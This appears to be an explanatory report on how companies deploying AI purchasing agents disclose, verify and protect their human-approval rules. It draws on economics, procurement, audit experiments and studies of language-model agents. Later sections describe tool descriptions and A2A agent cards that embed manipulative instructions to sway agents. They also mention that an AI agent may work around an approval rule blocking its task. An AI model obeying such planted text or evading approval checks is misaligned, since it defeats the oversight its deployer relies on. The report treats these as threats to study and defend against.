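*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this research into models where people can withhold information but not lie, and models where they can lie without consequences. Deployers fall between the two, because they can lie about their oversight but may face consequences if anyone finds out.

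Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, worked out how large that cost must be for agents that advertise their skills to other agents. Each agent provider knows whether it is reliable, but callers, the parties that want to hire an agent, do not. Callers give more work or higher fees to the providers they trust more. The letter g stands for what an unreliable provider would gain by passing as reliable.

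Mittal's first theorem covers advertisements that are free and unchecked. If one advertisement earned more trust than another, every provider using the weaker one would switch to the stronger one, because switching is free. In equilibrium, therefore, every advertisement earns the same trust, based on the average provider, so no provider will pay to become reliable if the only reward for reliability is callers' trust.

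The second theorem adds a credential that costs reliable providers some amount and unreliable providers that amount plus c. The credential separates the two groups if it costs reliable providers no more than g and unreliable ones more than g. If reliable providers get it for free, the condition is c > g, meaning that a false claim must cost more to sustain than it brings in.

Mittal illustrated this with a simulation in which reliable providers succeed at 92% of tasks and unreliable ones at 55%. Half the providers were reliable at the start. With unchecked advertisements, almost none were still investing in reliability after a few rounds, and callers' success rate fell to 55%. When faking cost 1.5 times the gain, 58% of providers invested in reliability and callers' success rate stayed near 92%. The outcome switched exactly where the cost of faking equalled the gain (c = g), as the theorem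 requires. The evidence is a proof and a simulation, with no field data. Mittal chose the success rates, and the simulation ran no language models.

The model is about whether an agent can do a task, and only part of it applies to oversight. The first theorem applies, because the statement "a person reviews large orders" is as easy to copy as any list of skills. The prediction that nobody will invest is less convincing for oversight, because deployers lose money on their own agents' bad purchases and so have reason to review orders even if no supplier rewards them for it.

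The second theorem is harder to apply because it requires someone who can make faking expensive. A caller can test an agent's skill by giving it a task with a known answer, but a supplier can't easily test whether a customer's manager reads what she approves without sending a deliberately faulty quote. Mittal suggests that outside evaluators publish tests that anyone can rerun, but accepts that the trust problem returns where nobody can reproduce the result. That includes disclosures about a manager's approvals, because nobody can rerun her past decisions.

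A disclosure can also be false because of an honest mistake. Mittal worries mainly about agents that are confidently wrong about their own abilities, and a deployer can be just as wrong about its staff. If the deployer sincerely believes that its managers read every request, the threat of a penalty for lying will not change what it says, but an outside test of the managers might.

### When a certificate helps

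A certificate is the obvious way to make false claims costly, but its value depends on which deployers hold it. Suppose that half of all deployers actually review their large orders, that 1% of orders go wrong with review and 5% without, and that every deployer places the same number of orders. The table applies these assumptions to 100 deployers.

| Situation | Real reviewers holding it | Others holding it | Orders that go wrong among holders | Orders that go wrong among the rest |
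|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone simply claims review | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3% | – |
| Demanding certificate | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.7% | 5% |
| Badly chosen certificate | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 3.7% | 2.5% |

In the first row, the "certificate" is just the claim itself. A supplier that believes it expects 1% of orders to go wrong, but 3% do, the same as if it had ignored the claim. With the demanding certificate, all the real reviewers qualify, and so do 20% of the others. Holders have an error rate of (50 × 1% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 60, or about 1.7%. This certificate is useful despite the ten false holders, and a supplier also learns to be careful with deployers that lack it.

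In the last row, only 30% of real reviewers hold the certificate, compared with 60% of the others. The rate of bad orders among holders is (15 × 1% + 30 × 5%) ÷ 45, or about 3.7%. A supplier that dealt only with certified deployers would therefore get more bad orders than one that chose at random. A supplier that knew these figures could treat the certificate as a warning, but one that assumed every holder was a real reviewer would get nearly four times as many bad orders as it expected.

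In this example, the certificate helps whenever real reviewers are more likely than others to hold it, and misleads when they are less likely to. The situation in the last row could arise naturally, because a careful deployer with long-standing suppliers may not bother to apply, while a deployer that strangers distrust has a strong reason to, particularly if the certifier checks little. Dranove and Jin's review also covers whether certifiers report accurately and without bias. Researchers have found adverse selection among some real website seals, as a later section describes.

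### How large a penalty must be

Penalties can also make false claims unprofitable. Suppose a false claim of human review is worth $20,000 to a deployer and has a 10% chance of being discovered. A deployer that lies will pay a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the deployer must also give back the $20,000 when caught, a penalty above $180,000 is enough. Without repayment, the threshold is $40,000 if the chance of detection is 50% and $2 million if it is 1%.

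A supplier would struggle to impose a $200,000 penalty over a $15,000 server order. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment that is far out of proportion to the likely loss, and a small deployer might go bankrupt before paying the penalty. Raising the chance of detection is probably more practical, for example by checking the approval behind a few randomly chosen orders.

Losing future business can also be a penalty for a false claim. In a 1981 model by the economists Klein and Leffler, sellers keep quality high because they would otherwise lose future profits. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on that model. Mittal gives a rough formula for the same effect among agents, in which a 10% chance of detection in each period means that lost business alone deters a false claim only if the deployer values the next period's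 profit at more than about 91% of this period's. A company that expects to buy from the same suppliers for years could meet that condition, but one that can start again under a new name could not.

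## What others can gain from knowing approval limits

A true disclosure can also hurt the deployer that makes it. An outsider who knows a purchasing agent's approval limit could use it to bargain for a higher price, to split an order into parts small enough to avoid human review, or to choose which company to defraud. Secrecy protects against some of these uses better than others, and other protections often work better.

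### Bargaining up to the limit

The buyer in the server purchase meant to let its agent spend up to $10,000 without approval. Suppose a supplier would sell a small batch of servers for as little as $8,000, and ordinary haggling would end at $8,800. If the supplier knows the limit, it may hold out for $9,900, since nobody at the buyer is likely to look at the price. The buyer would then pay an extra $1,100.

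A badly designed agent may wrongly treat its approval limit as the most that the buyer would pay. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger called policy exploitation, in which one agent finds a flaw in another and builds its negotiating strategy around that flaw. An agent that accepts any price within its limit has such a flaw, whether or not the limit is public.

A known limit can also help the buyer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain from being visibly unable to concede. Suppose the supplier wants $10,400 for the servers but would give up $500 to close today rather than wait three days for approval. If the buyer can show that its agent has no authority to pay more than $10,000, it should get the servers for about that price, saving $400.

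A buyer that publishes its limit will therefore probably pay more on orders that would have settled well below the limit and less on those that would have settled just above it. Competition should keep the increases small, because a supplier that holds out for $9,900 can lose the order to one that quotes $8,900.

### Splitting an order to stay below the limit

Under the agent's original limit of $20,000, a $39,000 order would need approval, but two orders of $19,500 would not. Under the corrected limit of $10,000, avoiding approval would take four orders of $9,750. A supplier might propose "staged deliveries" to avoid a manager who would question the price. The buyer's own staff might like the idea too, because approval takes time. An AI agent may also find its own way around an approval rule that keeps it from finishing a task.

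Economists have looked for this behaviour in public procurement by counting the contracts of each value. The counts would change smoothly across a threshold if officials ignored it, so a pile of contracts just below it and a gap just above it suggest that someone adjusted the values. Palguta and Pertold used this method in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017) to study a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below new thresholds. After the reform, contracts bunched just under the thresholds. The manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to a firm that could conceal its owners. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), Szucs found similar bunching in Hungary below the value at which agencies had to hold an open auction.

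An official can get a contract under a threshold by splitting it, trimming it or understating its expected value, and the counts don't show which. As insiders, the officials would also have known the thresholds even if the law had kept them secret from bidders. So these studies are good evidence that people who know a limit and gain by avoiding review will often stay just below it, but weaker evidence of how much harm comes from telling outsiders the limit.

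US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money is legal. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency, examined 278 investigations in which the agency had seized money mainly because it suspected splitting. Where the auditors could establish the source of the money, it was legal in about nine cases out of ten. The agency chose which cases to pursue, so the sample can't show how common splitting is. But it suggests that a public limit changes the behaviour of outsiders with no other crime to hide, who may only want to avoid paperwork or attention.

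US banking law addresses this without secrecy by requiring a bank to add together the cash deposits that it knows one person made in a business day, so two deposits of $6,000 count as $12,000. A deployer could similarly apply its limit to everything the agent spends with one supplier over 30 days. The second $19,500 order would bring the total to $39,000 and go to a manager. A supplier could still wait a month or sell through a sister company, but both take more effort than sending two invoices.

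### Choosing which company to attack

A fraudster can use published approval limits to compare companies they have never dealt with. Suppose fake invoices fool purchasing agents 2% of the time and managers catch every fake they review. An invoice just under the limit then earns the fraudster an average of about $20 from a company with a $1,000 limit and about $1,000 from one with a $50,000 limit. If both companies publish their limits, the fraudster will concentrate on the one with the higher limit, and the stricter company may see fewer attacks than before.

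If suppliers can infer from a deployer's silence that its oversight is weak, fraudsters can too. This complicates the economic argument that suppliers should treat silence as a bad sign.

Research on hacking gives mixed evidence about whether attackers use company disclosures in this way. Ettredge, Guo and Li found that US companies that mentioned having trade secrets in their regulatory filings were, on average, more than 30% more likely to suffer a breach. This is presumably a relative increase, so a 1% risk would become about 1.3%. Ettredge says in Diepenbrock's *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds* (2018) that more disclosure pleases investors but also helps competitors and attackers. However, companies that mention trade secrets probably have more worth stealing, so the secrets themselves may explain part of the difference. These disclosures also show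 attackers what they could take, but not how the company protects it.

Disclosures about protection look less dangerous. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), reviewed the research when it wrote a rule on cybersecurity disclosure. One study found no statistically significant link between how specific a company's disclosures were and whether it later had an incident. Another found that disclosures using terms about processes were less likely than vaguer ones to be related to a later breach announcement. Companies with good security may have more to write about, and they could leave out anything that seemed risky. The SEC warned that the findings might not apply to its rule, because uniform disclosures make it easier to spot the weaker companies. Approval limits would be even easier to compare because they are numbers.

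### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, has to stay private. Security engineers now apply this principle to much more than ciphers, because many people need to know how a system works and some of them will reveal it.

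An approval limit is hard to keep secret. Companies tend to choose round numbers, their employees know them, and a regular supplier can notice that small orders clear in minutes while larger ones take a day. If a deployer's oversight works only while suppliers don't know the limit, the deployer should assume that it has already failed with some of them.

The military has the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain when each approach is right by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of widely used software can help defenders a great deal, because many people can find and fix its flaws, while attackers could have tested the software anyway. Publishing a map of a minefield mainly helps the attacker.

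In Swire's model, a hidden defence works best against the first attack. It loses its value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless the defender can change the defence between attempts. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks factors such as the attacker's learning as high or low, without numbers.

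A supplier that trades with the buyer every week has many chances to learn its approval limit, so secrecy gives little protection against that supplier. A fraudster who sends one fake invoice to each of a thousand companies learns almost nothing about any of them beforehand, so secrecy protects better against the fraudster. Disclosure also helps defenders less than it does with software, because outsiders can't repair a company's approval limit. An honest supplier that knows the limit can still hold a $39,000 order until a manager approves it.

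Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's comparison of computer and physical security, because people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice a hack. Similarly, an order split to stay under an approval limit looks like two ordinary orders, so a deployer may never find out that suppliers are exploiting its limit. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal every detail. This objection is especially relevant to an oversight configuration because its parts carry very different risks.

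| Part of the configuration | Does it still work if everyone knows it? | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for incidents | Yes, and outsiders need to know it | Anyone |
| Rule that a person approves large orders | Yes | Anyone |
| Share of small orders that people review at random | Yes, if nobody can predict which ones | Anyone |
| Approver's role and name | Yes, but a fraudster could impersonate or pressure a named person | Anyone for the role, current suppliers for the name |
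| Exact approval limit | Only if the system adds up split orders, and suppliers may still bargain up to it | Selected suppliers, or only an auditor |
| Hours when nobody monitors the agent | No | An auditor |
| Approval by default when nobody answers | No | An auditor, until the deployer fixes it |

The entries on monitoring gaps and default approval are weaknesses, and a deployer that hides them is relying on nobody finding out. For example, if unanswered requests are approved automatically after 24 hours, a fraudster who learns this can send invoices just before a holiday. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the deployer should remove the default, not that it should announce it while it is still in use.

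The exact limit is harder to classify because security is only one reason to hide it. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's later work, treats competition as a separate reason. If a deployer adds up split orders and reviews some small ones, publishing its limit might not expose it to more fraud, but it might still keep the limit private to get better prices.

### The US rule on cybersecurity disclosure

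In March 2022 the SEC proposed that public companies report serious cybersecurity incidents and describe how they manage the risk. It received more than 150 comment letters. Some commenters warned that detailed incident reports would give attackers a "road map", and others raised similar objections to describing a company's defences.

The commission partly agreed. Its final rule, published in August 2023, dropped proposed requirements to disclose how a company prevents and detects attacks, how it would recover, and what it changed after earlier incidents. Companies must describe their "processes" instead of their "policies and procedures", a change meant to keep out operational details that attackers could use. They must say whether they use outside security firms but needn't name them. For a serious incident, they must report its main features and its effect on the business, but no longer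 have to say whether they have fixed the problem.

The SEC kept the requirement that companies describe the board's oversight and management's role. The rule's list of details to consider includes the responsible managers' expertise and how they stay informed. The commission also refused to let companies keep an incident secret until they had contained it. They must report it within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The exception is when the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The commission accepted that a report might still tip off an attacker, but judged that investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

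Some advocates for investors wanted companies with no cybersecurity policies to say so. An opponent replied that attackers might target companies that seemed unsophisticated. The final rule requires companies to describe their processes, "if any", and the SEC expected investors to draw conclusions from whether a company described any. Attackers can draw the same conclusions, so this compromise does more to spare companies an embarrassing admission than to protect them.

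The SEC's rule also makes it harder to avoid reporting an attack by splitting it into smaller incidents. Some commenters wanted a numerical trigger for reports, such as a percentage of revenue, but the SEC kept its test of whether an incident matters to investors, which has no published figure to stay below. It also defined an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so a company can't treat a long attack as many small ones. A deployer could likewise define an order to include a series of related purchases.

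The rule took effect in September 2023. SIFMA's *Reforming Regulation S-K’s Cybersecurity Disclosures (Joint Trades)* (2026), an April letter from five financial trade associations, asks the commission to rescind both the annual disclosures and the incident reports. The associations repeat the warning about security and argue that compliance takes companies' resources away from defending their systems. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying the annual disclosures, partly to avoid "shaming" companies, according to the law firm BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

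In January 2026, the commission announced that it would reform Regulation S-K, the disclosure requirements that include the annual cybersecurity section (Taft, *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). But its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026), concerns executive pay and would not amend the cybersecurity section, so the 2023 requirements appear to remain in force.

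### Hiding the number, varying it and reviewing at random

Automatic brakes can protect resources that many companies' agents share, such as the water in a reservoir, by slowing or pausing the agents once total use passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues would hide this threshold from participants. A company that knew it could have its agent take as much as possible without setting off the brakes.

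That advice is about a platform's emergency brakes, not a deployer's approval limits. The same report suggests that a shared agreement could require participants to enforce usage limits on their own agents, which they could do only if they knew those limits. A supplier doesn't need to know when a platform-wide brake will trigger, but it can benefit from knowing that a large order requires approval.

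A deployer can provide most of this benefit by publishing the rule without the number: "A manager approves purchases above a set limit. Suppliers may ask for proof of approval." An honest supplier with a $39,000 order then knows it can ask for that proof, while a dishonest one that wants to avoid approval by splitting the order has to guess how small each part must be.

A supplier could still work out the limit from the live check described earlier, in which it asks whether the agent may commit the buyer to a given amount. If the supplier can ask about any amount, it can start in the middle of the possible range and halve the range with each question. Six questions would narrow a limit between $0 and $64,000 to a $1,000 range. The system should therefore answer only about an order whose terms both sides have settled, and it should restrict repeated attempts.

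Changing the limit also helps, but a supplier that sells every week can soon work out a limit that changes only monthly. Setting a new random limit for each order works better. If each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5,000 and $15,000, a $9,750 order has a 47.5% chance of going to a manager. For four such orders, the chance that a manager sees at least one is 92%. The deployer can publish this method in full, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, because nobody can predict the next limit. The drawback is that nearly half of all honest $9,750 orders would also have to wait for approval.

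Reviewing a random 10% of the orders below a fixed limit takes less work. If the system picks each order independently, reviewers have a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of seeing at least one of *n* split orders. That chance is 19% for the two orders of $19,500, 34% for the four of $9,750 and 65% for ten smaller ones. Random review is therefore more likely to catch a supplier that splits orders habitually than one that does it once. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one of four orders, the deployer would have to review about 44% of the orders below the limit.

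A reviewer may see a split order without recognising it, because a $9,750 server purchase looks normal by itself. If reviewers recognise only half of the split orders they see, the chance of catching a set of four falls from 34% to about 19%. Showing reviewers the supplier's other recent orders should help. A review after the servers have shipped may expose the supplier but won't stop the purchase.

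The prospect of review can also deter splitting. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports an experiment on road projects in about 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly check their project, while the rest faced the usual chance of about 4%. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, though it also led to more hiring of project officials' relatives. A deployer introducing a 10% review should expect a smaller effect, since the chance of an audit in the experiment rose from 4% to 100%. But the villagers could respond only because they knew about the audits, which is a reason for a deployer to publish its review rate while keeping its selections unpredictable.

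## Experiments on auditors, disclosing firms and AI agents that read claims

The auditors in Olken's Indonesian experiment worked for the government. A deployer that wants to show suppliers that its oversight works is more likely to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do for SOC 2 reports. The best experimental evidence on that arrangement comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat audit trial

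Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report, but the factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

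The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the factories under a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
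- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats, from $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported dust and soot within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Some 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the repeats.

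Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings showed it. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off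 the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Factories cleaned up where an honest report would lead to a heavy penalty. Similarly, an honest audit of a deployer's oversight will probably improve that oversight only if suppliers treat a bad result as a reason to change their terms.

### What an agent audit could copy

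A single deployer can't credibly assign itself a random auditor, because it would control the list of candidates. A marketplace or industry body could randomly assign auditors to all its members and pay them from membership fees. This suits federated governance, but in open environments nobody has the power to assign auditors.

A second auditor can easily recheck the parts of an oversight configuration that are stored in software, by looking up the approval limit and reading the same logs. Rechecking whether a manager reads what she approves is harder. A factory's chimney gives off similar smoke ten days later, but the manager decided on each past order only once. The second auditor would have to plant new faulty orders and compare the results, which would vary by chance. A manager who catches 90% of faulty orders on average could easily catch 19 out of 20 in one test and 17 in the next.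 A scheme that pays auditors for accuracy would therefore need larger tests to avoid penalising honest auditors for chance differences.

The planted orders should also come without warning. Factories in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment on those days. A manager who knows the week of an audit could likewise read requests carefully only during that week.

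The clustering just below the limit suggests that pass marks may distort audit reports. If suppliers waive deposits for any deployer whose reviewers catch at least 18 of 20 planted orders, and deployers choose their own auditors, suppliers should be suspicious if many reports give a score of exactly 18.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how well any one of them would work alone. Auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that it helped, but this part of the comparison was not randomised. They also argue that repeat checks would be weak alone, because a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. A marketplace that adds spot checks but still lets deployers choose their own auditors probably wouldn't get results as good as Gujarat's.

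### How people interpret silence

An honest audit is of little use to a supplier if the deployer hides the result and the supplier doesn't treat the silence as a bad sign. Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts that this won't happen, because readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. In each round, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high. If everyone reasons as the theory predicts, senders gain by showing any number except 1.

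In practice, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. These two mistakes reinforce each other. If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender is silent, for example, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. The senders seem to have understood this, since their predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

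Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A player who learns the hidden number after each round soon discovers what silence usually means. Suppliers rarely get feedback this clear, so they may also be too trusting. When an order goes through without trouble, the supplier still doesn't know whether anyone reviewed it.

Other experiments have mostly found the same thing. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann summarise earlier work as showing that disclosure is generally incomplete, and that the senders with the worst information are not the only ones who hide it. In *Naivety about hidden information* (2019), Montero and Sheth tried to make receivers warier through consultation and a more realistic context, but neither changed receivers' guesses much. They also found that senders with middling information would have earned more by disclosing it more often. Some deployers with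 decent but imperfect oversight may likewise be losing business by not disclosing it. Competition between senders seems to help more. In a related experiment, it increased disclosure and left receivers better off, though they became no more sceptical of silence.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had several attributes and could disclose some while omitting others. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of the omitted attributes, especially when only one was disclosed, but receivers did not. A deployer that publishes its strict approval limit but omits that no one oversees its agents at night may therefore not raise suspicion. A standard form that prints "not stated" beside each blank item might make the omission easier to notice.

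These games show how people treat missing facts when every stated fact is true. They leave out lying, which is a large part of the problem with self-declarations. A procurement department, which compares many vendors and can ask them questions, might also learn faster than laboratory players.

### How agents respond to descriptions

A supplier's AI agent may be the first or only reader of a deployer's oversight statement. Language models often choose between tools by reading short descriptions written by the tools' makers, which can contain the same kind of unsupported claims as an oversight statement. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such claims affect a model's choice. They gave ten models a user's request and two tools that worked identically, then added a claim to one tool's description. Each comparison used 1,316 test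 cases per model.

The table shows how often the models correctly used the tool with the added claim, followed by how often they used the unedited one. A model could use both, so some pairs add up to more than 100%.

| Claim added to the description | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the best tool and the model should use it | 88% v 11% | 87% v 0% | 82% v 7% |
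| Someone actively maintains it | 88% v 21% | 84% v 2% | 62% v 31% |
| A well-known AI company trusts it | 62% v 48% | 76% v 9% | 55% v 39% |
| It has over 100,000 users | 65% v 51% | 59% v 27% | 52% v 44% |

The first row mixes a boast with an instruction, but the others are plain factual claims, similar to "a manager reviews large orders". The models had no evidence for any of these claims. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only one of the ten that the researchers describe as focused on reasoning, was the most sensitive to the boast, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to have made it more sceptical.

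The order in which tools were listed also affected which one the model used. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions, it correctly used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders, so this bias doesn't explain the figures in the table.

The models gave some weight, and often a great deal, to claims that took no effort to make and that nobody had checked. But the two tools were identical, so a model lost nothing by believing the claim. A person choosing between two identical drills might also take the one with the longer list of merits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent would accept a worse price from a supplier that makes such claims.

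If selling agents give similar weight to a claim of human review, every buyer will soon make the claim and it won't help sellers tell buyers apart, as Mittal's first theorem predicts.

These experiments don't show whether agents discount such claims more or less than people do, because the laboratory senders couldn't lie and the tool study had no human participants. People and agents do seem to treat silence differently. Laboratory receivers were too generous to senders who said nothing, while GPT-4.1 mostly passed over the tool whose description didn't mention maintenance.

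GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Some newer evidence suggests that wording still affects small open models. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 used a tool in 45% of attempts at one set of tasks under one description and 92% under another. When the researchers moved the description into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, Qwen3-8B used the tool every time in another set of tasks. The effect of an oversight statement could therefore depend on where a supplier's software inserts it. But these tests measured only whether a model used a tool, and a company might not trust models this small with a $15,000 order.

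Choosing a trading partner also involves searching, asking questions and comparing offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that includes these steps. Agents for synthetic customers look for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the agents of synthetic businesses, receive proposals and pay. The best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers when the search function was ideal, but they did much worse as the market grew.

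All the models had a strong bias towards the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. An agent that accepts the first workable offer won't spend much effort comparing oversight statements. The bias also puts cautious agents at a disadvantage, since a server supplier whose agent asks for proof of approval before quoting a price may lose the order to one that quotes immediately. The supplier would do better to quote first and ask for the proof before shipping.

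### Agent cards as untrusted input

Agent cards bring these problems into dealings between companies, because an agent may read an unfamiliar company's card and decide whether to deal with it before any person looks. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid A2A cards. Two people independently labelled each card from its text. After resolving their few disagreements, they classed 282 cards as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card's marketing text included an instruction to recommend its agent above others.

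The researchers then asked nine language models to judge the same cards. The results for three of them show the trade-off.

| Model | Problem cards flagged (of 28) | Harmless cards flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 missed nothing, but a supplier that relied on it would have to turn away or manually check nearly half of its honest customers.

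Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had only 28 problem cards from real use, so they also made their own. They created ten manipulated versions of each of 60 harmless cards, using tricks such as hidden instructions, exaggerated performance claims and disguised web addresses. The best judge caught 97% of the manipulated versions and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On another 260 cards, which a language model had written from scratch, the nine judges' detection rates ranged from 26% to 92%. Screening can therefore work well, but a supplier has to test the model it plans to use.

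Even a perfect score would mean only that the judge recognises suspicious text, because the people who labelled the real cards didn't check whether the agents behaved as described. A card that passes the screen may still be false, as may a signed one. For example, "A manager approves every order above $10,000" is calm, specific and plausible, so a judge has no reason to flag it, even if the company has no such manager.

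A machine-read oversight statement should therefore count as untrusted input, because it may contain text that manipulates the reader and because it may be false. Manipulation has a fairly good technical remedy. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues run their judge as a separate model with no tools or memory, so a card that hijacks the judge can't make it spend money. A supplier could go further and have a simple program extract only fixed fields, such as the approval limit and the contact for incidents, so that the supplier's trading agent never sees the free text.

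To guard against false statements, the supplier can let a claim make its agent more careful but never less careful. If a buyer's file says that orders above $10,000 need approval, the agent can hold a $15,000 order and ask for approval. If the statement is wrong, the only harm is a delay. But if the file says that the buyer's agent may commit $50,000 alone, the supplier should confirm this with the buyer's own system before relying on it. The supplier also has to confirm that the file belongs to the buyer, because a rival could publish a fake one to hold up the buyer's orders.

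Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents information about how a tool has behaved in the past, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents. The equivalent for oversight might be a marketplace's record of how many orders each buyer has later disowned, which a buyer can't improve by rewriting its own description.

### Testing disclosure between companies

None of these experiments had a real company disclose how it oversees its AI agents to a real trading partner. The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, which a supplier can't do to a customer. The laboratory players had a single number to reveal, and the language models chose between tools that cost the same. The results therefore can't show how much a deployer would improve its terms by proving that its managers review large orders, or how often suppliers would use a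 published limit to raise prices or split orders.

In *Verification Required* (2026), one AI system tries to persuade another, which can pay to check the claims. The games vary the cost and reliability of the checks. This brings the design closer to a commercial deal in one respect, because cost and reliability are the main things a supplier would weigh before asking for proof of approval.

A marketplace could test disclosure on real companies by showing suppliers the verified approval rules of a random half of its buyers, then comparing prices, disputes and split orders between the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disputed orders from 3% to 2%, it would need about 3,800 orders in each half, and more if a few buyers placed most of them.

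## Technical prototypes for proving that an oversight step took place

Engineers are working on two ways to verify the approval rules that a marketplace could show suppliers. Remote attestation can show that an order was handled by a particular program, such as one that holds large orders for approval. An approval receipt can show that the holder of a particular key approved the order. Working software exists for both, but there is little sign yet that companies use either in dealings with each other.

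### How remote attestation works

A buyer could publish the code of a thorough approval program and secretly run a lax one. Remote attestation makes it possible to detect this switch. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that a computer's hardware isolates so that even the company using the computer can't alter what happens inside. The platform then signs a statement about what ran there.

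Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure in general terms. In the server purchase, it would work as follows:

1. The buyer loads its purchasing program into the protected environment.
2. The environment computes a hash of the program. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code.
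3. The program runs. It takes in the supplier's quote and produces an order.
4. The program computes a second hash, from the quote and the order together. The environment puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key that the platform protects and the buyer can't reach. Amazon and Intel both offer such platforms.
5. The supplier checks the signature, computes the first hash itself from the program's published code, and computes the second from the quote it sent and the order it received.

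If everything matches, that program produced the order from that quote. The program has to be public so that the supplier can compute its hash. But the program can load private material once the environment has hashed the program itself, so the buyer can keep its agent's instructions secret.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

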